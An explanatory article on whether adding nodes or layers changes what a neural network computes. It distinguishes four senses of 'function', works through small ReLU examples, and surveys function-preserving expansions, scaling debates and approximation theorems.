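# Does adding nodes or layers change what a neural network computes?

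## What is being claimed, and four meanings of "function"

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than on rules that somebody wrote out. Each weight applies to a connection between two simple elements called nodes (also units or neurons). The nodes are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. In recent years, developers have improved networks largely by making them bigger. They can make a network wider by adding nodes to each layer, or deeper by adding layers.

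People disagree about whether a larger network computes something new or does the same thing as a smaller one, with more weights and finer precision. They disagree partly because the word "function" has at least four meanings here, and a claim that is true in one of them can be false in another. A network small enough to work out by hand helps to distinguish these meanings.

### A network with two nodes

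The network takes one number, x, and returns another, y:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network has one "hidden" layer between input and output, with two nodes, A and B. A node multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight) and then usually applies a simple non-linear rule. Here the rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Both nodes multiply the input x by 1. Node A has a bias of 0 and node B a bias of −0.5, so node B outputs zero until x passes 0.5. The network's output is 2 times node A minus 4 times node B.

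| x | Node A | Node B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Between 0 and 1, the graph is a tent that rises to 1 and falls again. The example comes from Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, which applies one more ReLU to the whole expression, with no effect between 0 and 1. The network has seven weights, counting an output bias of 0: two into the nodes, two biases, two out of the nodes, and the output bias.

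In a real network, training sets these numbers. It uses a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Suppose the output at x = 0.75 should be 0.6, but the tent gives 0.5. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.01. Node B has the value 0.25 at this point, so raising its outgoing weight slightly raises the output by a quarter as much and reduces the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes like this to all the weights at once. If it could change only this weight, the weight would end at −3.6, because 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. But that would also change the output at x = 1 from 0 to 0.2. Changes that reduce the error on one example can increase it on another, so training aims for a low total loss across all the examples.

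### The four meanings

The tent is an input-output function, the mapping that a network with fixed weights computes from every possible input to its output. Changing one weight from −4 to −3.6 gives a similar but different input-output function.

A network's architecture is its arrangement of nodes and connections. The architecture's function class is the set of all input-output functions it can produce as the weights vary. In our network's class, every function has a graph with at most two bends. Without node B, the graph can bend only once and is flat on one side of the bend, so it can't rise and then fall. The tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the smaller network's graph must differ from it by at least 0.5 at some input, whatever the weights are and however many decimal places they are stored to.

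"Function" can also refer to how a network gets its answer, its internal procedure. Here is another network with two hidden nodes:

y = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x)

For every x from 0 to 1, this network returns exactly what the original returns, so nobody could tell the two apart from outputs in that range alone. But the original doubles x and subtracts a correction once x passes 0.5, while this network subtracts twice the distance between x and 0.5 from 1. At x = 1, the original's nodes hold 1 and 0.5, and this network's nodes hold 0.5 and 0.

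The remaining meaning is the everyday one, in which a thermostat's function is to keep a room warm. A language model's function in this sense is the task it trains on, mostly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Gwern (2020) stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and is 117 times the size of GPT-2, came from "merely next-word prediction training". Developers have since added other kinds of training, but they could add them to a small model too, so the change in task does not come from size.

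"Only the weights and the precision change" is therefore four claims, and different observations bear on each.

| Meaning of "function" | What the claim then amounts to | What would make it true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | The larger network gives the smaller one's answers with smaller errors | Gains come only on inputs that the smaller network already got roughly right | On some kind of input the smaller network does no better than chance and the larger one succeeds |
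| Function class | The smaller architecture can come close to anything the larger one can carry out | A proof that suitable weights for the smaller one always exist | A function that the larger one carries out and the smaller one misses by a fixed margin, whatever its weights |
| Internal procedure | The larger network takes the same steps, perhaps in finer stages | Its stages match stages of the smaller network | Its answers depend on steps that have no counterpart in the smaller network |
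| Training task | The larger network trains on the same task | Both have the same loss and the same kind of data | A developer changed the loss or the data along with the size |

The training task needs no experiment, because adding nodes doesn't change what the loss measures. The other three meanings do need testing, and their answers may differ. For example, node B certainly enlarges the function class, but whether training would ever produce a tent with it depends on the data.

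### What "only the weights change" leaves open

The phrase can describe the largest change a network ever goes through, although it sounds modest. Setting node B's outgoing weight to 0 turns the tent into the straight line y = 2x. A randomly initialised language model produces gibberish, and it differs from the same model after training only in its weights. Changing weights is how an input-output function changes, so a change in weights does not show that the function stayed the same.

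The phrase is inaccurate when the networks differ in size. Adding a third node to our example adds an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, which raises the number of parameters from seven to ten. We could treat the third node as having been there all along with an outgoing weight of 0. That is a valid way to count, but it makes the phrase true of any enlargement of this kind, including those that turn a line into a tent, so the phrase is then not very informative.

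"Precision" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of digits in each weight, which adding nodes doesn't change, or how close the outputs are to the right answers. People usually mean the latter and measure it by the loss, which is an average over everything the network does and so can hide large differences in a specific ability. Gwern compares a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random with a model that always picks the right pronoun. He estimates that their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, on a scale where blind guessing scores 8 bits and a human reader scores about 0.7. Measured by the loss, the second model is only slightly more precise, though it has an ability that the first lacks altogether.

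### Transformers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can take in information from the vector at an earlier noun. Then a feed-forward network, of the same general kind as our two-node example but usually with thousands of nodes, processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more set of weights turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

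A layer does not replace the vector that comes into it. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the rule in two steps that combine into

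h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream entering layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and m(l) is what the small network then adds, with attention's contribution included in its input. Suppose the stream had only two entries, 1.0 and 0.2. Attention might add 0.1 to the first and the small network 0.9 to the second, which gives 1.1 and 1.1. The 0.1 is a small correction to an existing value, while the 0.9 puts a largely new result in an entry that was almost empty. A layer can also erase what an earlier layer wrote. The equation alone therefore supports neither side of the dispute, because adding to a running sum can produce both small corrections and new results.

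"A larger model" is also ambiguous, since it can have more layers, wider layers or both. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists 28 layers for both the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the Qwen 2.5 language model, so the larger of the two is wider but no deeper. The 14-billion-weight version has 48 layers and the 32-billion-weight version has 64. Anyone comparing two models should first check how they differ in size, because a finding about added layers may not carry over to added nodes.

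### The refinement view and the new-computation view

The refinement view is that added parts mainly make the same computation more precise. Csordás and colleagues take this view of depth. They grant that more layers should in theory allow more complex computation, but conclude from their measurements that deeper models use the extra layers for "more fine-grained adjustments to the residual". Their best evidence comes from comparing two separately trained Qwen models. Layers at the same relative depth matched each other best, as if the larger model had spread the smaller one's computation over more steps. Hu and colleagues agree about depth but think width has a different effect. They write that "wider models gain new capabilities, while deeper models primarily gain precision". All their measurements concern layers, so their claim about width is closer to a conjecture.

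In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) made an older and broader claim, that scaling mostly serves to "de-noise" capabilities that small models already have. His main evidence was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper's own comparison. But BERT-Large had its weights adjusted for each task, while GPT-3 got only some solved examples in its prompt, and nost himself argued that prompting understates what a model can do. When he published the piece, he said he no longer fully endorsed every claim in it. He predicted that future models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That forecast looks poor today, though a good part of the later progress came from new kinds of training, and it is hard to say how much size alone contributed.

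The new-computation view holds that added parts let a network carry out computations that the smaller one did not or could not. Gwern called the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "qualitatively distinct", mainly because GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. He argues that easy patterns run out. A network can lower its loss for a while by memorising sums, and tens of thousands of memorised sums may take up no more room than a general method for addition. But a big enough collection of text contains more sums than any network can memorise, and at some point the method that takes the least room is to do the arithmetic. Size matters in this argument because a small network may never get past the easy patterns. The example of picking up new tasks did not convince nost, since GPT-3 might only be using the examples to recognise a task it had already met in training. Both accounts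 predict that more examples help, so finding that they do does not show which account is right.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent version of the claim, supported by experiments. It opens with the sentence "Larger models learn tasks smaller models do not" and argues that this can remain true with unlimited training data, and even when some setting of the smaller model's weights would solve the task. In its account, a small network uses its nodes for common tasks, and training on those tasks keeps overwriting what it learns about rare ones. The limit then comes from what training finds rather than from the function class.

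Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one with Csordás and Manning, but the two papers concern different meanings of "function". The earlier paper is about internal procedure, mainly what the later layers of a deep model do. The newer one is about input-output functions, meaning which tasks a network of a given size ends up able to do. They could both be right, since a wider network might learn rare tasks that a narrow one loses and still spread its steps over its layers in much the same way. For the same reason, Gwern can consistently write that powerful networks are "'just' scaled-up weak NNs", because the recipe stays the same even though what it produces is, in his view, very different.

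### "A bigger pattern matcher"

Outside research papers, the refinement view mostly appears as the remark that a larger model is just a bigger pattern matcher. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao called language models "a very, very dense net". He said that more parameters make the net denser, "but it's still a net", with small holes in it. Cao runs a start-up that is building an alternative, so he may have an interest in this view. *Against LLM Reductionism* quotes a machine-learning researcher who called GPT-2 "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher". The essay objects that people often mean different things when they say that something is "just" pattern matching.

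Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as swapping fragments that have behaved alike. Suppose the training data show that AB followed by E gives 7, that CD followed by E also gives 7, and that AB followed by F gives 3. A pattern matcher treats AB and CD as interchangeable and answers 3 for CD followed by F. It can only guess on inputs that no chain of such swaps connects to a training example. In one of their artificial tasks, with 50 possible answers, a small transformer's accuracy on such inputs stayed at about 1 in 50 however long it trained. They also found that the need for data grew with the number of different tokens, at a rate that stayed about the same when they increased the model's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

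In that setting, the larger network was a bigger pattern matcher with the same boundary. But the researchers had deliberately filled the tasks with random rules, so that swapping fragments was the main thing left to learn. Ordinary text has many other regularities, and the result does not show that a large language model ignores them.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, object instead to calling language models "just" pattern matchers. They replaced most content words in a text with nonsense and asked language models to translate it back. In a sports article published the same day, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "had 88 receptions for 884 yards" from "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", although it got both team names wrong. They argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. These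 are selected examples and do not compare a small model with a large one, so they provide no evidence about the effect of size. They do make it harder to assume that a pattern matcher's abilities must be very limited.

### The order of the tests

For a particular network, it makes sense to begin with the test that assumes least, which is to insert the new nodes or layers and check by arithmetic whether any output changes at that moment. Function classes come next, first for feed-forward networks like the tent and then for transformers. Theorems settle much here, including depth separations, which show that some functions need few nodes in a deep network and far more in a shallow one. Such theorems establish that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so the next test is whether training uses the added parts. Only then is it worth examining trained language models, by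 matching the layers of a small one against those of a large one and by removing layers to see what happens. The last test is how much of the larger model's behaviour could have been predicted from smaller ones.

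## Adding nodes or layers without changing the output

Engineers can add nodes or layers to a trained network and choose the new weights so that the larger network gives the same output as the smaller one for every input. Researchers call such methods function-preserving expansions. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes two for image classifiers, one for adding nodes and one for adding layers. Engineers often trained many versions of a network one after another, each from random weights and sometimes for a month. The two methods were meant to let a larger version start from what the smaller one had already learned.

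### Adding a node

To widen a layer, copy one of its nodes together with its incoming weight and bias, then split the outgoing weight between the original and the copy. In the tent network from the previous section, node B has an outgoing weight of −4. After copying, each of the two B nodes gets −2:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.75 this gives 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before. The output is unchanged for every x because the two B terms add up to the old one.

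The general rule covers any number of copies. Suppose a layer grows from n nodes to q. Let g(j) be the original node from which node j of the larger layer comes. The first n nodes come from themselves, and the rest are copies of originals picked at random. Let c(j) be the number of nodes in the larger layer that share node j's original. Then:

- incoming weights of node j = incoming weights of g(j)
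- outgoing weights of node j = outgoing weights of g(j) ÷ c(j)

Now change one weight. Move the copy's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, which means changing its bias from −0.5 to −0.75:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

| x | Original | After copying | After moving the copy's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
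| 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The graph now rises to 1, stays there until 0.75 and then falls. Over the whole line it has three kinks, at 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and two hidden ReLU nodes can produce at most two. Growing the network didn't change its output, but changing one weight afterwards produced a function that the smaller network couldn't compute.

The new node is necessary over the whole line, but not if we only care about inputs between 0 and 1. On that range, the two-node network y = 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75) gives exactly the same values as the three-node network. The two differ only below 0, where the two-node network's output keeps falling as x decreases while the three-node network's output stays at zero.

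We moved the threshold by hand, but gradient descent could not have done so from this starting point. Both B nodes hold the same value and have the same outgoing weight, so every training step changes them by the same amount. They remain copies, and the network can still compute only what a two-node network can. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies, so the output is only approximately preserved. They omit the noise when training already includes randomness that separates the copies, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes at each step. Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly, for example into −1 and −3, would also preserve the output and let the two thresholds move at different speeds.

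Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a language model with about 8 million weights and compared several starting points. One used exact copies, and another kept the old network in one half and left the added half dormant. Both preserve the output, so comparing outputs right after growth can't show which will train better. In training runs of 128 steps, the exact copies did better with shuffled data order and dropout, and the dormant start did better without either. This is weak evidence because the model was tiny and the runs very short, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

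One way to widen a layer without copying a node is to add a node whose outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights can be anything. Suppose we add C = ReLU(x − 0.25) to the tent with an outgoing weight of 0, and the target at x = 0.75 is again 0.6 instead of the current 0.5. C outputs 0.5 there, so the first training step raises its outgoing weight. Moving C's threshold has no effect on the network's output while that weight is zero. If a new node's incoming weights and bias were also zero, it would output zero everywhere and gradient descent would never change its weights or bias.

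*Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) adds nodes in pairs. The two nodes in each pair have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, say 5 and −5, so their effects cancel. Unlike Net2Net's splitting, this leaves all the old weights unchanged.

### Adding a layer

To deepen a network, insert a layer that passes its input through. If φ is the non-linear rule and W the layer's weights, then

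h = φ(W·h_previous) becomes h = φ(U·φ(W·h_previous))

where U starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output stays the same if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v), that is, if applying the rule twice gives the same result as applying it once. ReLU qualifies, because its output is never negative and a second ReLU leaves it alone.

In the tent network, the new layer goes between the hidden nodes and the output. It has two nodes, A′ = ReLU(1·A + 0·B) and B′ = ReLU(0·A + 1·B), and the output becomes 2A′ − 4B′. At x = 0.75, A and A′ are both 0.75, B and B′ are both 0.25, and y is still 0.5. The position matters because a ReLU layer placed after the output would turn the −0.5 at x = 1.25 into 0.

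Here too, changing one weight later can make use of the added capacity. If the weight on B in A′ changes from 0 to −3, giving A′ = ReLU(A − 3B), the graph has kinks at 0, 0.5 and 0.75, although no layer has more than two nodes.

The method fails for the sigmoid, an older rule that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of 0.75 is about 0.679, and the sigmoid of 0.679 is about 0.664, so applying it a second time changes the value. Other weights don't help, because undoing a sigmoid requires a curved function, and a layer's weights can only stretch and shift values before the next sigmoid applies. Painter notes that tanh, another common rule, fails in the same way.

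Pooling layers, which replace neighbouring values with their average or maximum, have no pass-through setting either. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2018) inserted them and trained the enlarged network to match the old one's outputs, so they were preserved only approximately. The paper also extended copying from nodes to whole layers by running N copies of a layer side by side and dividing each copy's output by N.

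### Layers that never enlarge the function class

An inserted layer needs its non-linear rule. Without one, two layers in a row multiply out to a single matrix:

W2·(W1·x) = (W2·W1)·x

One linear layer can do everything that a stack of linear layers can, just as multiplying a number by 6 does the same thing as doubling it and then tripling it. The layers' biases also combine into one bias. The stack may even be able to do less than a single layer. If ten inputs pass through a middle layer with a single node on the way to ten outputs, all the outputs depend on that node's value.

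The extra layer still changes how the network trains. For example, a network y = w·x with w = 1 computes the same function as a two-layer network y = w2·w1·x with both weights equal to 1. If both networks train for one step on the example x = 1 with a target of 2, using squared error and a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that scales each step), the single weight moves to 1.2. Each weight in the two-layer network also moves to 1.2, but their product is 1.44, so the deeper network's output is closer to the target after that step.

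The order reverses when training starts closer to zero. A single weight starting at w = 0.01 rises to about 0.41, while two weights starting at 0.1, whose product is also 0.01, reach a product of only about 0.02. So a change in the training curve after adding a layer is not, on its own, evidence that the network can compute anything new.

### Transformers

*Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) gives six ways to enlarge a transformer, each with a proof that the output stays the same. Following them requires a little more detail about attention, which runs as several "heads" in parallel. Each head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others, and the resulting scores determine how much information it takes from each position. An output matrix then adds the heads' results to the residual stream.

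| What grows | New weights that start at zero | Old weights to rescale |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the feed-forward network | Outgoing weights of the new nodes | None |
| Number of attention heads | Rows of the output matrix that read the new heads | None |
| Length of each head's result | Rows of the output matrix that read the new entries | None |
| Length of keys and queries | Weights that produce the new key entries | Key weights, multiplied by √(new length ÷ old length) |
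| Length of the stream's vectors | All weights and biases that write to the new entries, including token and position vectors | Normalisation weights, multiplied by √(old length ÷ new length) |
| Number of layers | Output weights of attention and of the feed-forward network, and the latter's output bias | None |

In every row, the new parts can compute anything, because new weights set to zero keep their results from reaching the old computation. The other new weights can be random, so there are no identical copies to separate.

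Adding a layer is easier here than in the tent network. If both parts of the new layer add zero, the stream passes through unchanged, whatever non-linear rule the layer uses. This includes rules that would fail in Net2Net. The linear collapse can still apply to widening. No non-linear rule is applied between the weights that produce a head's result and the output matrix, so making that result longer than the stream's vectors wouldn't enlarge the function class.

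Two of the expansions require adjusting old weights. For example, attention divides its scores by the square root of the number of entries in each key. Going from 64 entries to 256 would halve every score, so the old key weights have to double.

The other correction concerns normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part of a layer processes it. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. If the stream's entries are 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, and the normalised entries are 0.85 and 1.13. Appending two zeros lowers the root mean square to 2.5, so the original entries are normalised to 1.2 and 1.6, making them too large by a factor of √2. Multiplying the normalisation weights by √(2/4) cancels the error exactly.

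LayerNorm, which the original transformer used, is harder to handle because it also subtracts the average. For 3 and 4, that leaves −0.5 and 0.5. With the two added zeros, the old entries become 1.25 and 2.25, and multiplying both by the same number can't turn them back into −0.5 and 0.5. Gesmundo and Maile point out that some earlier methods were only nearly function-preserving for this reason. Duplicating the whole vector, as 3, 4, 3, 4, would keep both the average and the spread, but the new width must then be a whole-number multiple of the old one.

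Image classifiers often use batch normalisation, which depends on statistics over many examples. Chen and colleagues had to run training data through the network to estimate those statistics before inserting a layer. According to Painter, the expanded network preserves the original function only on average.

### Copying whole blocks of layers

Developers also enlarge language models by repeating trained layers as they are, which does change the output. For example, the tent network gives 0.5 at x = 0.75, but running it twice gives 1 because the second pass takes 0.5 as its input.

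Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, made two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B model. They removed the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, then joined the two into a 48-layer model. Layers 9 to 24 of the original therefore appear twice, and layer 24 of the first copy feeds into layer 9 of the second, which had only received input from layer 8 before. Removing the 16 layers around the join was meant to reduce this mismatch. The new model still performed worse than Mistral at first, but it recovered quickly with further training.

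After that training, the model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Its score was much higher on school mathematics problems (55.5, up from 37.8) but only slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (65.5, up from 64.2). The larger model also had more training, so we can't tell from these scores how much the added layers contributed.

The same model can be enlarged to the same size with or without preserving its output. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) enlarges the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B to 48 layers in several ways. One is SOLAR's method, which changes the output. Another, LLaMA PRO, inserts a copied layer after every second layer and starts the copy's output at zero, which leaves the model's output unchanged. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes plain stacking of layers as a method that does not preserve the function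 but works well in practice.

### Checking a real network

An enlargement can be checked by running the old and new networks on the same inputs, with dropout switched off, and finding the largest difference between their raw output scores, before these are turned into probabilities. Benchmark accuracy is too coarse for this check. In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), for example, growing a language model did not severely reduce its accuracy, even though outputs for the same input could differ.

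The test inputs should be many and varied, including some unlike the training data. The tent and the previous section's second two-node network give the same outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but at x = −0.25 the tent returns 0 and the other network returns −0.5. Testing a finite set of inputs can't prove that two networks always agree, so it's best to have an algebraic proof as well. The test then mainly catches mistakes in the code.

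Small differences in the output may come from rounding. A computer can store half of −4 exactly but not a third of it, and adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Repeating the comparison with more digits per number can show whether rounding is the cause. A rounding difference should shrink, but one caused by a forgotten normalisation correction will stay about the same.

If a method of adding nodes or layers preserves the output for any weights in the smaller network, the larger architecture can compute every function the smaller one can. It may not be able to compute any others, as when the added layers are linear. A changed output doesn't prove that the network has gained an ability either, since damaging a network also changes its output.

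### After further training

*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026) shows how completely a preserved function can change later. Lok enlarged a transformer from 12 layers to 48, and from 253 million to 857 million weights. Each new layer's contribution was multiplied by a gate, a single weight that started at zero. On a test batch, the largest difference between the old and new models' scores was 0.00.

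Lok then froze the old weights and trained only the new layers and gates on a collection of books. This changed the function the model computed, even though the old weights stayed the same. Its perplexity on its original Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to more than 92. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.)

When the network grew, only the 36 gates could affect the output, because each gate multiplied everything else in its layer by zero. Lok found that all 36 still had independent effects after training, and took this as evidence of lasting new capacity. The main check for whether the old weights could have produced similar effects tried only 64 random directions of change in those weights, so it can't rule this out. It also doesn't measure whether the new effects are useful.

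To judge whether enlarging a trained network is useful, we need to compare it with a network of the same final size trained from scratch. In the original Net2Net experiments, an image classifier that started from a network with about 30% as many weights in most layers reached the same accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner. Painter got a similar result with small classifiers. Networks widened in three function-preserving ways ended between 69.6% and 69.9% accuracy, and training from scratch also reached 69.9%. Adding random weights, which disturbs the output, gave 70.2%. Preserving the function did not raise final accuracy in these experiments.

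There is little public evidence from the largest language models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on growing a model to 120 billion weights, reports that developers commonly grow models but rarely publish the recipes that work. The most careful comparison among smaller models is *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), in which Mallik, Janowski and colleagues widened language models to sizes of up to 1.2 billion weights and trained them on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight.

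They also tested a cruder method than Net2Net, which does not preserve the output. It multiplies the old weights by 0.4, sets the new weights to zero, then adds noise to all of them. It consistently beat Net2Net. It also beat training from scratch, most reliably when the model doubled in size, but this advantage shrank when the model grew more or trained longer. In their runs with the most computation, models trained from scratch overtook the Net2Net models by the end.

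The main comparison favours growth because it doesn't count the training of the small model. Even so, preserving the function seems to give only a temporary head start, and it can become a disadvantage if the copies are slow to diverge.

However, models with equal loss can behave differently. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights in two ways. Some had their full depth from the start. Others began shallow and grew four layers at a time by copying layers from the middle, which does not preserve the output. The final architectures were the same, so the function classes were identical.

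At the larger size, the losses were also nearly identical, at 1.96 or 1.97. But the conventionally trained model solved 13.8% of mathematical word problems, while two versions of the grown model solved 16.1% and 18.6%. After extra training on mathematical text, that gap narrowed to about one percentage point, but the grown models stayed more than ten points ahead on a set of artificial reasoning tasks. The results were less consistent at the smaller size, where one grown model did slightly worse than the conventional one on the artificial tasks before the extra training.

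The 1.7-billion-weight models also differed internally. On a task that involved tracking variables, Kapl and colleagues read off an answer after each layer. The conventional model had reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Two networks with the same architecture and loss can therefore differ in their internal procedure because of how they grew.

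## What a larger feed-forward network can compute that a smaller one cannot

Function-preserving expansions don't show whether the larger architecture can compute anything that the smaller one can't. For feed-forward networks, theorems answer much of that question. The oldest example of a function that requires a larger network has only four possible inputs.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network without a hidden layer can only compute a weighted sum, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. Whatever the weights are,

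f(0,0) + f(1,1) = w1 + w2 + 2b = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

In a network with no hidden layer and a linear output, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). Exclusive-or requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no weights can compute it. The sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs 0.5 is off by exactly 0.5 each time, so no network without a hidden layer has a lower worst-case error.

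The perceptron, an early kind of network that returns 1 if the weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, fails for the same reason. Both terms on the right would have to be positive and neither term on the left could be, so the two sides couldn't be equal.

Two hidden nodes are enough:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | First node | Second node | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
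| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is the tent network applied to half the sum of the inputs. One hidden node wouldn't be enough, because the output couldn't both rise and fall, just as the tent's couldn't without node B.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems about perceptrons that add up the results of fixed tests on the inputs, with limits on how much of the input each test can use. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of its inputs are 1 only if at least one test uses all the inputs. Exclusive-or is the case with two inputs. People often credit the book with a proof that neural networks can't compute exclusive-or, but it did not prove that networks with several trained layers have the same limits. Minsky and Papert did suspect that adding layers would not help much.

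### One hidden layer with enough nodes

The universal approximation theorem supports the refinement view. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of it in 1989. They showed that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that error of the function at every point of the region.

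With ReLU and one input, the construction amounts to joining dots. Here is a network with four hidden nodes that follows x² between 0 and 1:

y = 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.75)

The four-node network matches the curve exactly at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and is linear between those points. Its largest error is 1/64, or about 0.0156. Doubling the number of nodes divides the error by four, so eight nodes reduce it to about 0.0039 and sixteen to about 0.001. The refinement view is most convincing here, because each larger network approximates the same curve more closely.

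*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, does the same with sigmoid nodes. An incoming weight of about 1,000 makes a sigmoid almost a step from 0 to 1. Two such nodes with outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.8 produce a bump 0.8 high between their steps. A row of bumps can approximate any continuous curve, and the chapter compares the result to a lookup table.

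The comparison with a table also shows that the universal approximation theorem gives no useful limit on the number of nodes. A table that covers ten values of each input needs ten entries for one input, a hundred for two and ten billion for ten. Other constructions may need far fewer nodes, but the theorem doesn't provide them. It also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. The theorem applies only to a bounded region of inputs, because the output of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its outermost bends and so eventually diverges from x².

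The theorem also concerns one-hidden-layer networks of every size taken together. A network of any fixed size can compute only a limited class of functions, and adding a node nearly always enlarges that class. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, calculated by how much. A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output has nine weights, counting biases. Doubling a hidden node's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, so one weight per hidden node is redundant. That leaves seven independent ways of changing the function. With a third hidden node, there are thirteen weights and ten independent ways. Grillo and Montúfar proved that subtracting the number of hidden nodes from the number of weights gives the right number for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at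 least two wide. This number is the maximum over all settings of the weights, and it can be lower at particular settings, such as just after someone copies a node.

### The same function at different depths

One hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough nodes, but for some functions the number of nodes needed depends enormously on the number of layers. Ho (1989), in *On Multi-Layered Connectionist Models*, compared adding width with adding layers by counting how many problems each enabled a network to solve, and concluded that adding width was better. That count doesn't show how large a network a particular problem requires.

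Feeding the output of one tent function T into another gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the graph of T(T(x)) contains two full tents and has four straight pieces. Each further tent doubles the number of pieces, so k tents in a row give a sawtooth with 2^k pieces.

Each tent costs one hidden layer of two nodes. If A and B are the nodes of the first tent, the second tent's nodes are

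A2 = ReLU(2A − 4B) and B2 = ReLU(2A − 4B − 0.5)

and the output is 2·A2 − 4·B2. At x = 0.125, A is 0.125 and B is 0, so A2 is 0.25, B2 is 0 and the output is 0.5. Ten tents take 20 hidden nodes and give 1,024 pieces.

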